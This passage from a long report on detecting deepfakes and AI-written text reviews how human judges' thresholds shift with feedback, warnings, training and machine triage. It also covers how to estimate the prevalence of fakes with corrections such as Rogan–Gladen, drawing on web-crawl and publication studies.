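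People still seem to lean towards judging videos real. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants judged whether the person in a clip was the one named. They accepted 26.7% of the manipulated clips but rejected only 9.6% of the genuine clips in one category. These figures cover different sets of clips, so they give only a rough idea of the participants' threshold.

Some other results that look like bias are about skill. *Is this real?* describes several experiments in which people rated synthetic faces as more real than actual ones, and moving the threshold can't fix that. Overall accuracy varies widely between tests, and it doesn't show whether people lean toward answering "real" or "fake". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people were right 85.2% of the time about portraits in a test that used generators from July 2025.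 In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), the average was 54%. At 54%, people can hardly tell real images from fakes, and their answers depend mostly on which way they already lean.

All these experiments ask people to look for fakes, which people rarely do while scrolling through a feed. Groh and colleagues also asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech. People expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, not much worse than in the direct tests of video, but a c of about +1.0, far stricter than any value in the table. People may have had doubts they didn't write down, so the true threshold is probably somewhat lower.

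Seeing one obvious fake beforehand made people more suspicious. Before judging any speeches, some participants saw a clip in which a man's face and glasses visibly transformed, while others saw it at the end. Those who saw it first voiced suspicion of real speeches 6.3 percentage points more often and of fake speeches 7.4 points more often, though the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. A well-publicised deepfake could likewise make the public doubt genuine videos more often, even if the share of fakes in their feeds stayed the same.

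## Whether human judges can be held to a chosen threshold

An operator can set a detector's threshold to a fixed number, but people's thresholds drift with the share of fakes, feedback and what they saw last. Researchers have tried several ways to keep people's thresholds where they should be. Some change how readily people answer "fake" (c), some make people better at telling fakes from real items (d′), and some do both. The difference matters because lowering c catches more fakes only by also flagging more real items.

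### Feedback

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, showed 443 people grids of Xs and Os for half a second each and asked which letter was more common. About half got feedback after every answer on whether they were right. Their d′ was 1.79, against 1.80 for those who got no feedback. In a second experiment, 60 people did 3,500 trials each over seven days. Both groups improved with practice at about the same rate, and feedback still didn't raise d′.

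Feedback reduced strong leanings towards one letter. The standard deviation of c across people was 0.21 with feedback and 0.25 without it, and the difference emerged within the first 30 answers. This small effect disappeared when the same people moved on to a similar task with coloured circles and no feedback. Wolfe found that a strict threshold carried over between blocks of skin lesions, but in that study the task stayed the same. A team that relies on feedback should probably keep giving it.

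Xs and Os were equally common, so pulling people towards a c of 0 was the right correction. When fakes are rare, feedback makes people more reluctant to call an item fake. Feedback moves people towards the threshold that suits the current mix of items when both errors count the same. It won't keep them at a fixed ceiling on false accusations, or make them treat a false accusation as ten times as bad as a miss. It also requires someone to know the right answer, which is rarely possible for a live stream of uploads.

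### Planting known cases

A team can give judges feedback on items it already knows to be real or fake. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wolfe's team did this in 2007 with simulated baggage X-rays. They inserted short bursts in which weapons were common and every answer got feedback between long stretches in which weapons were rare and there was no feedback. People became more willing to report a weapon and stayed that way after the burst ended.

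Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This also lets the employer measure each screener's hit rate, which real weapons are too rare to allow.

Both methods seem to work by changing how common people think targets are. Telling them the figure may not be enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two experiments in which cues about how likely a target was made no significant difference because people relied on how often they had seen one, but it calls the overall evidence inconclusive. False feedback can also shift the threshold. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were falsely told they had missed targets then reported targets more readily, and another on mammograms in which exaggerated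 reports of misses led people to overcorrect. An employer who tried this would be lying to staff about their performance and would have little idea how far the threshold had moved.

A moderation or fact-checking team could copy the bursts fairly easily, though nobody seems to have tried this with deepfakes. Each shift might start with 40 items of known origin, half of them fake, with the correct answer shown after each. A few more known items, without feedback, would then go into the ordinary queue to measure each person's threshold after the burst. If people flagged too many of the known real items, the team could put fewer fakes in the next burst. The fakes would have to come from current generators, because people trained on old, clumsy fakes will look for flaws that new fakes don't have. The software would also have to stop anyone from publishing a fact-check of a planted fake.

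Spreading planted fakes through the whole queue takes more work. In a stream of 1,000 items with 10 fakes, raising the share of fakes that people see to 20% takes about 240 planted fakes, which adds nearly a quarter to the workload. It also doesn't improve people's ability to tell fakes from real items (d′). In the study by Josephs and colleagues, participants who saw 20% fakes still flagged 16% of real clips. If judges performed the same way on this stream, they would flag about 158 of the 990 real items and catch five or six of the ten real-world fakes.

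Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses suits an airport, where a false alarm usually means a few minutes' search. A team whose flags lead to accusations may prefer fewer false alarms, even if it misses more fakes. It could plant genuine items that look suspicious and give judges feedback on every false alarm. Planting targets isn't a sure way to reduce misses, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

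### Warnings

Platforms often warn people that a video may be fake so that they will look harder. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,093 people in Britain with videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of the people who saw one deepfake among five videos noticed anything out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw five genuine videos. The researchers warned another group that at least one of the five was a deepfake and asked them to say which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, and 45% picked more than one video.

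The 21.6% makes people look worse at the task than they were, because each person had to be right about all five videos. Someone with a 74% chance of being right about each video, independently of the others, would get all five right about 22% of the time. People's accuracy on the face clips of Josephs and colleagues was close to 74%. Among people who picked a single video, 39% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

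Lewis and colleagues suspect that the warning made people doubt genuine videos too. Their design can't confirm this because the people who weren't warned answered a different question, and the published figures don't include the per-video rates needed to calculate d′ and c. But Lewis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve both real and fake videos. If that is the usual result, a warning lowers c without changing d′. It would then be a crude way to move the threshold, and would harm honest people by making others doubt their genuine videos.

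### Training

Training usually means showing people the flaws that generators leave, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges into the background. This raises d′, but it nearly always lowers c as well.

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, had 280 people judge 20 faces each. Some first saw a list of ten telltale flaws, with a reminder under every face. This group caught 69% of the fakes, compared with 52% for people without advice, but they also called 40% of the real faces fake, compared with 32%. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

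Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found the same pattern in 184 people, half of whom had a training session midway while the others took a break. Afterwards, the trained group caught 79% of fakes and flagged 37% of real faces as fake, compared with 58% and 22% for the others.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in 1,200 people, using many kinds of images. Tips with example pictures worked best.

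Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, may have more to gain from training. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave some super-recognisers and some ordinary participants a five-minute lesson that included ten practice faces with feedback.

The table gives d′ and c for each study. The values for Gray and colleagues are published averages, and the others are estimates from average hit and false-alarm rates.

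| Study and training | d′ without | d′ with | c without | c with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bray and colleagues, advice with reminders | 0.52 | 0.76 | +0.22 | −0.12 |
| Rehman and colleagues, training session | 0.99 | 1.15 | +0.29 | −0.24 |
| Geissler and colleagues, tips with pictures | 1.28 | 1.49 | +0.35 | +0.09 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.34 | 0.00 |

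In every row, training removed most or all of people's reluctance to answer "fake", which inflates the gain in fakes caught. Rehman and colleagues' trained group caught 21 percentage points more fakes than the other group, but its d′ implies a gain of only about 6 points if both groups had a false-alarm rate of 22%. By the same calculation, the gain from Geissler and colleagues' tips is about 8 points instead of 13, and the gain from Bray and colleagues' advice is about 10 instead of 17.

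The super-recognisers are the exception. Their average d′ and c imply that they flagged roughly 37% of real faces with or without training, so nearly all of their improvement was in skill. Gray and colleagues also showed people a real and an AI-made face side by side and asked which was which, a task that c does not affect. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, against 54% for untrained ones. Among ordinary participants, training was associated with a rise from 42%, which is below chance, to 48%, which is about chance. Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

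Geissler and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that their tips didn't make people more sceptical of real images. People correctly judged 80% of real images with the illustrated tips and 84% without them, and the margin of error on the difference runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. Two weeks later, the gain in fakes caught was no longer statistically significant. They also tested feedback as a separate lesson, showing people ten images and giving the answer after each, and like Haddara and Rahnev they found no improvement in skill.

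Some flaws are much better evidence of a fake than others. Bray and colleagues' participants cited accessories that "don't make sense" more than any other flaw, but almost as often for real faces as for fakes. They cited strange clothing fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but usually for actual fakes. Judges given a short list of these more reliable flaws would probably mistake fewer real faces for fakes than judges given a long list.

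Lists of flaws also go out of date. Rehman and colleagues' training raised the hit rate on faces from an older type of generator from about a quarter to 63%. It made little difference to faces from a newer type, which people in that test already caught about 90% of the time. If later generators stop leaving the listed flaws, training could lower c without raising d′.

A checklist that tells everyone to inspect the same cues may also suit some people badly. In *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), 31 hearing participants flagged 11.2% of genuine clips as fake, and 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants flagged 29.7%. Deaf participants caught only 41.2% of the fakes in which only the sound had changed. A team that sets a ceiling on false accusations would have to check each rater's rate separately.

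### Majority verdicts

An operator can set a threshold by pooling several people's answers, without asking any one person to hold to it. Majority verdicts in Josephs and colleagues' experiment were only slightly less accurate when fakes were rarer (82% correct, against 84% when fakes were more common).

The majority is steadier than its members because a change in c alters the verdict only on clips where opinion was nearly even. If 90% of viewers call a clip fake and some of them start to require more evidence, the majority still calls it fake, but if only 55% do, the verdict may flip. The 82% may also hide missed fakes, because most of those clips were real and Josephs and colleagues don't report the majority's hit rate separately.

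Pooling viewers' judgments helped less than it would have if people made mistakes independently. The researchers planned for about 15 viewers per clip. With a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, a majority of 15 independent viewers would be right about 97% of the time, compared with the observed 84%. The gap suggests that the same clips fooled most people. In Bray and colleagues' test, the majority misjudged one image in five, and adding more voters would not have corrected those errors. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which pooling improved the detection of AI-made faces and another in which it gave ordinary people no advantage.

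A shared lean towards "real" does more harm. Suppose that each judge catches 40% of fakes and flags 25% of real items, as people did in the 2021 study by Köbis and colleagues. Even if their errors are independent, a majority of 15 catches only 21% of fakes, because more than half of them have to overcome their reluctance. (It flags only 2% of real items, so the group is stricter than its members but also more skilled.)

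The operator can correct for this by changing the number of votes needed to call an item fake. If six "fake" votes out of 15 are enough, the same group catches 60% of fakes and flags 15% of real items, which is better on both counts than any one judge. The number of "fake" votes works like a detector's score, and the operator can set a threshold on it for a given prevalence or ceiling.

But vote counts drift when the judges' standards shift together. If they all become stricter and catch 30% of fakes while flagging 15% of real items, the six-vote rule catches only 28%. The operator has to keep checking the vote counts against items known to be real or fake, just as with a detector. Weighting votes by judges' stated confidence is unlikely to help much, since Bray and colleagues found that confidence was high and unrelated to accuracy.

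### Machine triage

Another approach is to change the mix of items people see so that the threshold they tend to adopt is closer to the right one. If a detector screens the stream and people judge only what it flags, the share of fakes in their queue equals the detector's positive predictive value. The detector with 80% hits and 1% false alarms would turn a stream with 1% fakes into a queue with about 45% fakes.

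If a missed fake and a false alarm are equally bad, a judge with a d′ of 1.29 who looks at the whole stream should use a c of about 3.6, which means answering "real" almost every time. In the queue the best c is about 0.2, and most people come close to that without help. The next table uses 10,000 items, 100 of them fake. For people who see the whole stream, it uses the rates that Josephs and colleagues measured when 20% of items were fake. This makes those people look better than they would be, because fakes are much rarer here. For people who see only the queue, it uses the rates measured at 50% fakes.

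| What people judge | Items to judge | Fakes caught | Real items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stream | 10,000 | 55 | about 1,580 |
| Only what the detector flags | 179 | 59 | 28 |

The 28 is probably too low, since real items that look fake to a detector may look odd to people too. Triage also can't make up for a weak judge when a false accusation is very harmful. If one false accusation counts as much as ten misses, the best c in the queue rises to about 1.9, and a judge with a d′ of 1.29 would confirm only about one in ten of the fakes there.

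The share of fakes in the queue also depends on their share of uploads. If fakes go from 1% to 2% of uploads, they go from 45% to 62% of the queue, and reviewers' thresholds may shift in response. An operator can steady the mix by adding randomly chosen unflagged items, which also means that an item's presence in the queue no longer proves that the detector flagged it.

Triage has been tested most thoroughly in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read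 those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.5% |

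Radiologists in the program's group did 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. But the trial aimed to show that the program did no worse on this measure, and it succeeded. The combined system caught more cancers at the same false-alarm rate, so it discriminated better, with a d′ of roughly 3.0 against 2.8, and did not merely recall women more readily.

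We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from triage and how much from the marks on the images. The results also don't apply directly to deepfakes. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, whereas a platform would probably let unflagged uploads through without human review. People who make fakes can also alter them to evade the software, which tumours don't do.

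### Do reviewers just agree with the machine?

Studies of deepfakes show people ignoring good advice more often than they show the problem usually raised against triage, that reviewers will approve whatever the machine flags and so adopt its threshold. Josephs and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh, Epstein and others (2022) in which people who saw a model's prediction adjusted their answer 24% of the time and switched sides 12% of the time. In another study they cite, people working with a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 63% of the time. In Josephs and colleagues' own experiment, the advice was always correct, but people's accuracy reached only 64.4% even with the more persuasive of two ways of showing it. People who were sure of their first answer took less notice of the advice, whether or not they were good at the task.

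However, people sometimes follow bad advice. Groh, Epstein and colleagues also found that the model's wrong predictions often made people less accurate.

None of these experiments closely resembles a queue in which the detector has flagged every item. In such a queue, reviewers' trust in the flags may depend on prevalence, because people cooperate less with a model after they have seen it make mistakes. When 1% of the stream is fake, more than half the flags are wrong, and reviewers who get feedback may learn to dismiss them. At 10%, nine flags in ten are right, and the same reviewers may learn to confirm them without looking closely. That habit would be more dangerous for honest people whose genuine items are flagged, and the detector's record would seem to justify it. An operator can test for it by adding genuine items to the queue as if the detector had flagged them, then comparing how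 often reviewers call them fake with how often they call similar unflagged items fake.

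## Whether the prevalence of fakes can be measured

Setting a threshold with the cost rule requires a figure for prevalence. The easiest figure to get is the flag rate, the share of incoming items that the detector flags, but it includes false alarms and leaves out the fakes that the detector misses.

### Correcting the flag rate

If π is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, a detector flags πH + (1 − π)F of the stream. Solving for π gives

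prevalence = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. They also set out a way to correct it, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of a stream and catches 80% of fakes. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, the estimated prevalence is 5.1%. If the false-alarm rate is 3%, the estimate falls to 2.6%, and if it is 5%, the estimate is zero because every flag could be a false alarm.

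When fakes are rare, an estimate of their prevalence depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. At one deepfake in 1,074 calls, a detector with 80% hits and 1% false alarms would flag 1.07% of calls, and only 0.07 percentage points of that would be deepfakes. An operator who believed the false-alarm rate was 1.1% would estimate that there were no deepfakes, and one who believed it was 0.9% would estimate more than twice the true prevalence. When fakes are common, the hit rate matters more. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 30% of a stream, the prevalence is 37% if it catches 80% of fakes and 74% if it catches 40%.

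A rough estimate of prevalence is often good enough, because the best threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds. If prevalence falls from 5.1% to 2.6%, β doubles, which raises the best c by about 0.2 for a detector with a d′ of 3.2. A detector running at 80% hits and 1% false alarms would move to about 73% and 0.5%. For a person with a d′ of 1.29, the same change raises the best c by about 0.5.

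The formula can also give a negative number when the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses an AI model to judge whether two reviewers made the same point, sets the estimate to zero in that case. Its error rates come from only 164 labelled pairs, so it allows for their uncertainty by redrawing them at random thousands of times and recalculating the estimate each time.

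No correction to a prevalence estimate can help if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked a transaction chatbot's conversations for defects. In one batch the judge flagged none, so the corrected estimate was zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Estimating a new mix from unlabelled scores

The flag rate uses only which side of the threshold each item falls on. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use every score, and need no labels from the new stream. Their procedure repeats the prior correction until the answer settles:

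1. Start by assuming that the new stream has the same share of fakes as the training set.
2. Correct every score in the stream for the current estimate of that share.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake items gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and 26% of a new stream scores 0.9. The average score gives a first estimate that 30.8% of the stream is fake. Adjusting the scores for that share and averaging again gives 24.3%. Repeating this gives 21.9%, then 20.8%, and the estimate settles at 20%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same answer here, with H at 90% and F at 10%, because a score with only two possible values contains no more information than a flag.

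Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with a neural network trained on a balanced set. When the target class made up 10% of a test set, the estimated share averaged 14.7%, and when it made up 90%, the estimate averaged 85.6%. A method based only on the network's classifications gave 18.1% and 80.9%. The procedure's estimates were still good enough to use for correcting the network's output. At a true share of 10%, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without correction, 93.6% when corrected with the estimated share, and 94.0% when corrected with the true share.

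The iterative procedure needs scores that are reasonably good probabilities. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a method without this requirement. It measures on labelled data how often the classifier gives each answer to each kind of item, counts the classifier's answers on the new stream, and solves for the mix of items that would produce those counts. With two kinds of item this is the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it extends to any number, so a platform could estimate the shares of cloned voices, face swaps and fully generated videos together. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, but a weak classifier gives a noisier estimate, and the method fails if the classifier can't tell two kinds apart at all.

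### What breaks the estimates

Both methods assume label shift, and Lipton and colleagues also require that every kind of item in the new stream appeared in the labelled data. A new generator breaks both conditions.

The correction underestimates prevalence for the journal whose detector missed nearly all Muse-Glimmer rewrites. With 40% of submissions coming from that model, the detector flagged about 2% of all submissions. The correction still assumes a 99% hit rate, so it estimates prevalence at 1.1%. An editor who treated both errors as equally bad would then set β to nearly 90 instead of 1.5, the correct value for 40% prevalence.

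An operator who looks at the full range of scores could see that something had changed if the new fakes scored in the middle of the scale, where neither the old fakes nor the real items used to fall. But if the new fakes score like human writing, no calculation on the scores alone can detect them.

Permitted AI editing can change real items too, which raises the false-alarm rate for honest authors. A correction that uses the old rate then counts the additional false alarms as cheating.

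### The study of five million web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) is the most careful published attempt to measure prevalence. It covers 5.1 million web pages, each with at least 500 characters of text, from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, took between January 2019 and August 2026. In the paper, a page counts as AI-generated if a language model wrote or edited it.

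The researchers used two detectors with fixed thresholds. Open Pangram, a free model from the company that sells the Pangram detector, was trained on labelled examples and scored every page. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models and needs no labelled examples, scored only pages containing some English.

The detectors' thresholds were set to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections. On English-only pages from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, which were treated as human-written, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% and Binoculars 3.0%. On pages that mixed English with another language, Open Pangram flagged 28.5%. In a random sample of 20,100 early pages, Open Pangram flagged 1,593, while the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two others and none of those 1,593, which supports treating the early flags as errors. The false alarms also clustered on particular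 websites, so page templates may have triggered some of them.

A second detector adds the most information when its errors are independent of the first one's. The researchers checked this on 1.77 million early pages that both detectors had scored. Both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 that independence would predict. Pangram and GPTZero are much further from independence, with false alarms that overlap well beyond chance.

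This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the comparison pools pages of all lengths. Open Pangram errs most on long pages and Binoculars on short ones. For English-only pages, the pooled rates predict about 1,800 joint false alarms by chance, but the rates within each length band predict only about 1,500. Joint errors may therefore be somewhat more common than chance among pages of similar length.

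On AI text, the two detectors did tend to miss the same items. On one benchmark each caught about 72% of the AI texts, so if they were independent, both would have missed about 8%. By the published counts, both missed about 13%. The researchers' model assumes independence for AI text as well, so it overstates the evidence that a page neither detector flagged was written by a human. The researchers expect this to make the estimates slightly too low.

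Binoculars was also nearly useless on web pages. It detected 34% to 73% of AI text in the benchmarks, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. A detector that flags pages almost at random will look independent of any other detector, so the estimates depend mainly on Open Pangram.

The researchers corrected for errors by fitting a statistical model that works like a Rogan–Gladen correction for each type of page. The model takes false-alarm rates from the early snapshots and hit rates from the benchmarks, and allows both to shift once after 2021. The table gives the results for August 2026.

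| Pages | Estimated share AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .net sites | 20.4% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The differences between types of site remain when the researchers give each type the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions.

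The published margin of error for the total, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrower than the real uncertainty. Fifteen versions of the model that allow the error rates to shift once, and prevalence to change over time, give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Keeping the error rates fixed gives 27.7%, but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false-alarm rate drift from one snapshot to the next. This version fit the data about equally well, but its estimate of prevalence at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or a worse detector, and after 2021 the researchers can tell the two apart only by making an assumption.

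The estimate for pages without English is the weakest because only one detector scored them, and its hit rate of 36% comes from texts that 2023 models wrote in only some of the languages. The estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the same fifteen versions.

### Why published figures differ

In July 2026, a month before the last of those snapshots, the Pew Research Center got a much lower figure from the same archive with the same detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of a random sample of English pages. Unlike the other study, Pew included short pages, which are less often AI-written, and reported the raw flag rate without correcting for the detector's errors. Pew says its cut-off flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A cut-off that strict probably misses more AI text. Assuming a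 1% false-alarm rate, correcting for errors raises Pew's 10% to about 13% if the detector catches 72% of AI pages, and to about 26% if it catches 36%.

The larger study tried to reconcile its estimate with Pew's. It calculated that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without the study's own text extraction. It says this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range.

Estimates also depend on the age of the pages. Pew found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites a figure of about 35% for English pages newly archived by mid-2025. It also cites an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers.

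Estimates of the AI-written share of scientific abstracts depend heavily on the method. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) compared two methods on computer-science preprints from arXiv: the detector Pangram, and a method developed by Weixin Liang and colleagues that estimates the AI share of a whole collection from how often certain adjectives occur. On papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram flagged nothing, but the word-based method put the AI share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for others. Elazar and Antoniak therefore used these figures as false-positive rates to correct the word-based estimates for each group separately with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Applying the 1.9% rate to reviews would have left most of their error in place.

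Even after the correction, the word-based method put the AI share of 2025 review papers at 28%, while Pangram put it at 43%. For reviews in computational linguistics, the word-based estimate was higher, at 22% to Pangram's 11%. Since neither method is consistently higher, an operator can't convert one kind of figure into the other.

Liang and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 6.5% to 16.9% for peer reviews is a share of the text. Later studies count flagged reviews and subtract an estimated false-alarm rate. A review in which a chatbot wrote one paragraph adds a little to the first kind of figure but may count as a whole review in the second. The 56% from the admissions study is a share of applicants, and the share of essays is lower.

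| What was counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages, raw flags | July 2026 | 10% |
| English web pages dated after ChatGPT, raw flags | July 2026 | 35% |
| English-only web pages of 500 characters or more, corrected | August 2026 | 33% |
| Articles in American newspapers | summer 2025 | 9% |
| Computer-science review papers, words / Pangram | 2025 | 28% / 43% |
| Other computer-science papers, words / Pangram | 2025 | 19% / 23% |

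### Deepfakes in calls, news and feeds

These figures are all for text. Deepfakes are harder to count, because researchers have no archive of phone calls or private messages to sample and no detector with a well-tested error rate. Even the call-centre figure of one in 1,074 doesn't come from testing a random sample of calls. Other public figures for calls come mostly from companies that sell call screening, and often describe growth in attempted fraud rather than the share of calls that are fake.

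The best-known figure for social media is also a company's own. Meta reported that during the major elections of 2024, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. That percentage covers only items that fact-checkers chose to examine and found false, so it is a poor estimate of the share of fakes among all posts.

Counts of harm are more common. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, used crime complaints, incident databases and victim surveys to argue that the main harms from deepfakes since 2022 have been fake sexual images that people make of others they know and scams with cloned voices. Raza also found that 71% of 438 papers on deepfake detection dealt with fakes of public figures. Counts of harm can show where detectors are most needed, but they don't measure prevalence, because nobody knows how many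 genuine calls or images there were for each reported fake.

### Uploads, plays, reports and disputes

Even with a perfect count, a platform's prevalence of fakes depends on whether uploads or plays are counted. The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about 34% of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated, but that these tracks made up only about 0.5% of plays, and that many of those plays were fraudulent. Both percentages come from Deezer's own detector. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is about 2 for uploads and about 200 for plays.

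Web pages show a milder version of the same effect. The most-linked sites have the lowest share of AI text. They hold only about 4% of the pages in the web study, but someone following links at random would land on them about 30% of the time. A page that someone reads is therefore probably less likely to be AI-written than a page picked at random from the web.

Reporting, by contrast, raises the share of fakes. If 1% of uploads are fake, and users report 20% of the fakes and 1% of the real items, about 17% of reported items are fake. Items that someone disputes in court or in an appeal are another stream.

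Prevalence should be measured among the items that the detector or person judges. A platform that scans every upload once should use the share of fakes among uploads, and its moderators, who see only reported items, should use the share among those. If the platform moves the same detector from one job to the other, it has to change the threshold, even if the total number of fakes stays the same.

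### When a detector's flags set its next threshold

An operator with no outside estimate of prevalence may use the detector's own flag rate instead and reset the threshold to match. This does little harm if the detector is good, but it can cause serious errors if the detector is weak.

Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1.29 sees a stream in which 20% of items are fake, and both errors are equally bad. The operator starts with the right threshold, but the judge flags only 10% of items, because the best threshold for a judge this weak lets most fakes through. If the operator takes this as the prevalence and raises the threshold to match, the judge flags 3.7%. Repeating the process gives 0.7%, then about 0.01%, so the judge flags almost nothing although a fifth of the stream is still fake. In a stream with 80% fakes, the same process ends with the judge flagging almost everything.

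The Rogan–Gladen correction would stop this at the first step by turning the 10% back into 20%, but only while the assumed error rates are correct. When fakes from a new generator get past the detector, the corrected estimate falls, the operator raises the threshold, and the detector catches even fewer of the new fakes.

Checking only the flagged items doesn't solve this circular problem either, because it shows how many flags were wrong but not how many fakes were missed.

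### Small random samples

A random sample of the stream, drawn without regard to the detector's score, gives an estimate of the prevalence of fakes. Someone must establish the origin of each sampled item without relying on the detector, such as by calling the customer back, asking for the original camera file or tracing the first upload. If 50 of 1,000 items are fake, the prevalence is probably between about 3.8% and 6.5%, which is precise enough to set a threshold.

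Checking 1,000 items thoroughly takes a lot of work, and an operator can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by sampling flagged items more heavily. Suppose a stream of 100,000 items contains 1,000 fakes, and the detector with 80% hits and 1% false alarms flags 1,790 items. Checking 1,000 items at random gives an estimate of 1% with a standard error of about 0.31 points. Checking 300 flagged and 700 unflagged items, then weighting each group by its size, cuts the standard error to about 0.17 points. The unflagged sample is essential because the fakes the detector missed are all among the unflagged items.

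Sampling works poorly when fakes are very rare. In a call centre with one deepfake in 1,074 calls, a sample of 1,000 calls has about a 39% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the operator can still conclude that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

The checkers make errors too. If they wrongly call 2% of real items fake, a stream with 1% fakes will appear to have about 3%. The checkers must also work without seeing the detector's verdict, unlike the people who labelled the disputed audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

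For text, there may be no known answers to check an estimate against. Elazar and Antoniak say they couldn't measure their detectors' errors on recent papers, because nobody knows which ones a language model wrote. Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate on writing that predates language models, but they have to measure the hit rate on texts they generate themselves, and that rate may be wrong for the texts people submit.

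An operator who can't get a usable estimate of prevalence can fall back on the min-max criterion, which Saerens and colleagues mention. It sets the threshold for the least favourable prevalence, so that the average harm is the same whatever the true prevalence is. If missed fakes and false alarms are equally harmful, this is the equal-error threshold, where the detector with a d′ of 3.2 misclassifies 5.7% of both real items and fakes. If only 1% of 10,000 items were fake, it would make about 570 errors, ten times as many as with the best threshold for that prevalence.

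## What a false accusation and a missed fake cost

Besides prevalence, the cost rule requires the number of missed fakes that would be as bad as one false accusation. Anyone who sets a fixed ceiling or acts on a likelihood ratio has to judge this number too. Nobody seems to have measured it. The evidence consists of individual cases, a few official counts of fraud and abuse, and some experiments on trust.

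### Writers, researchers and musicians

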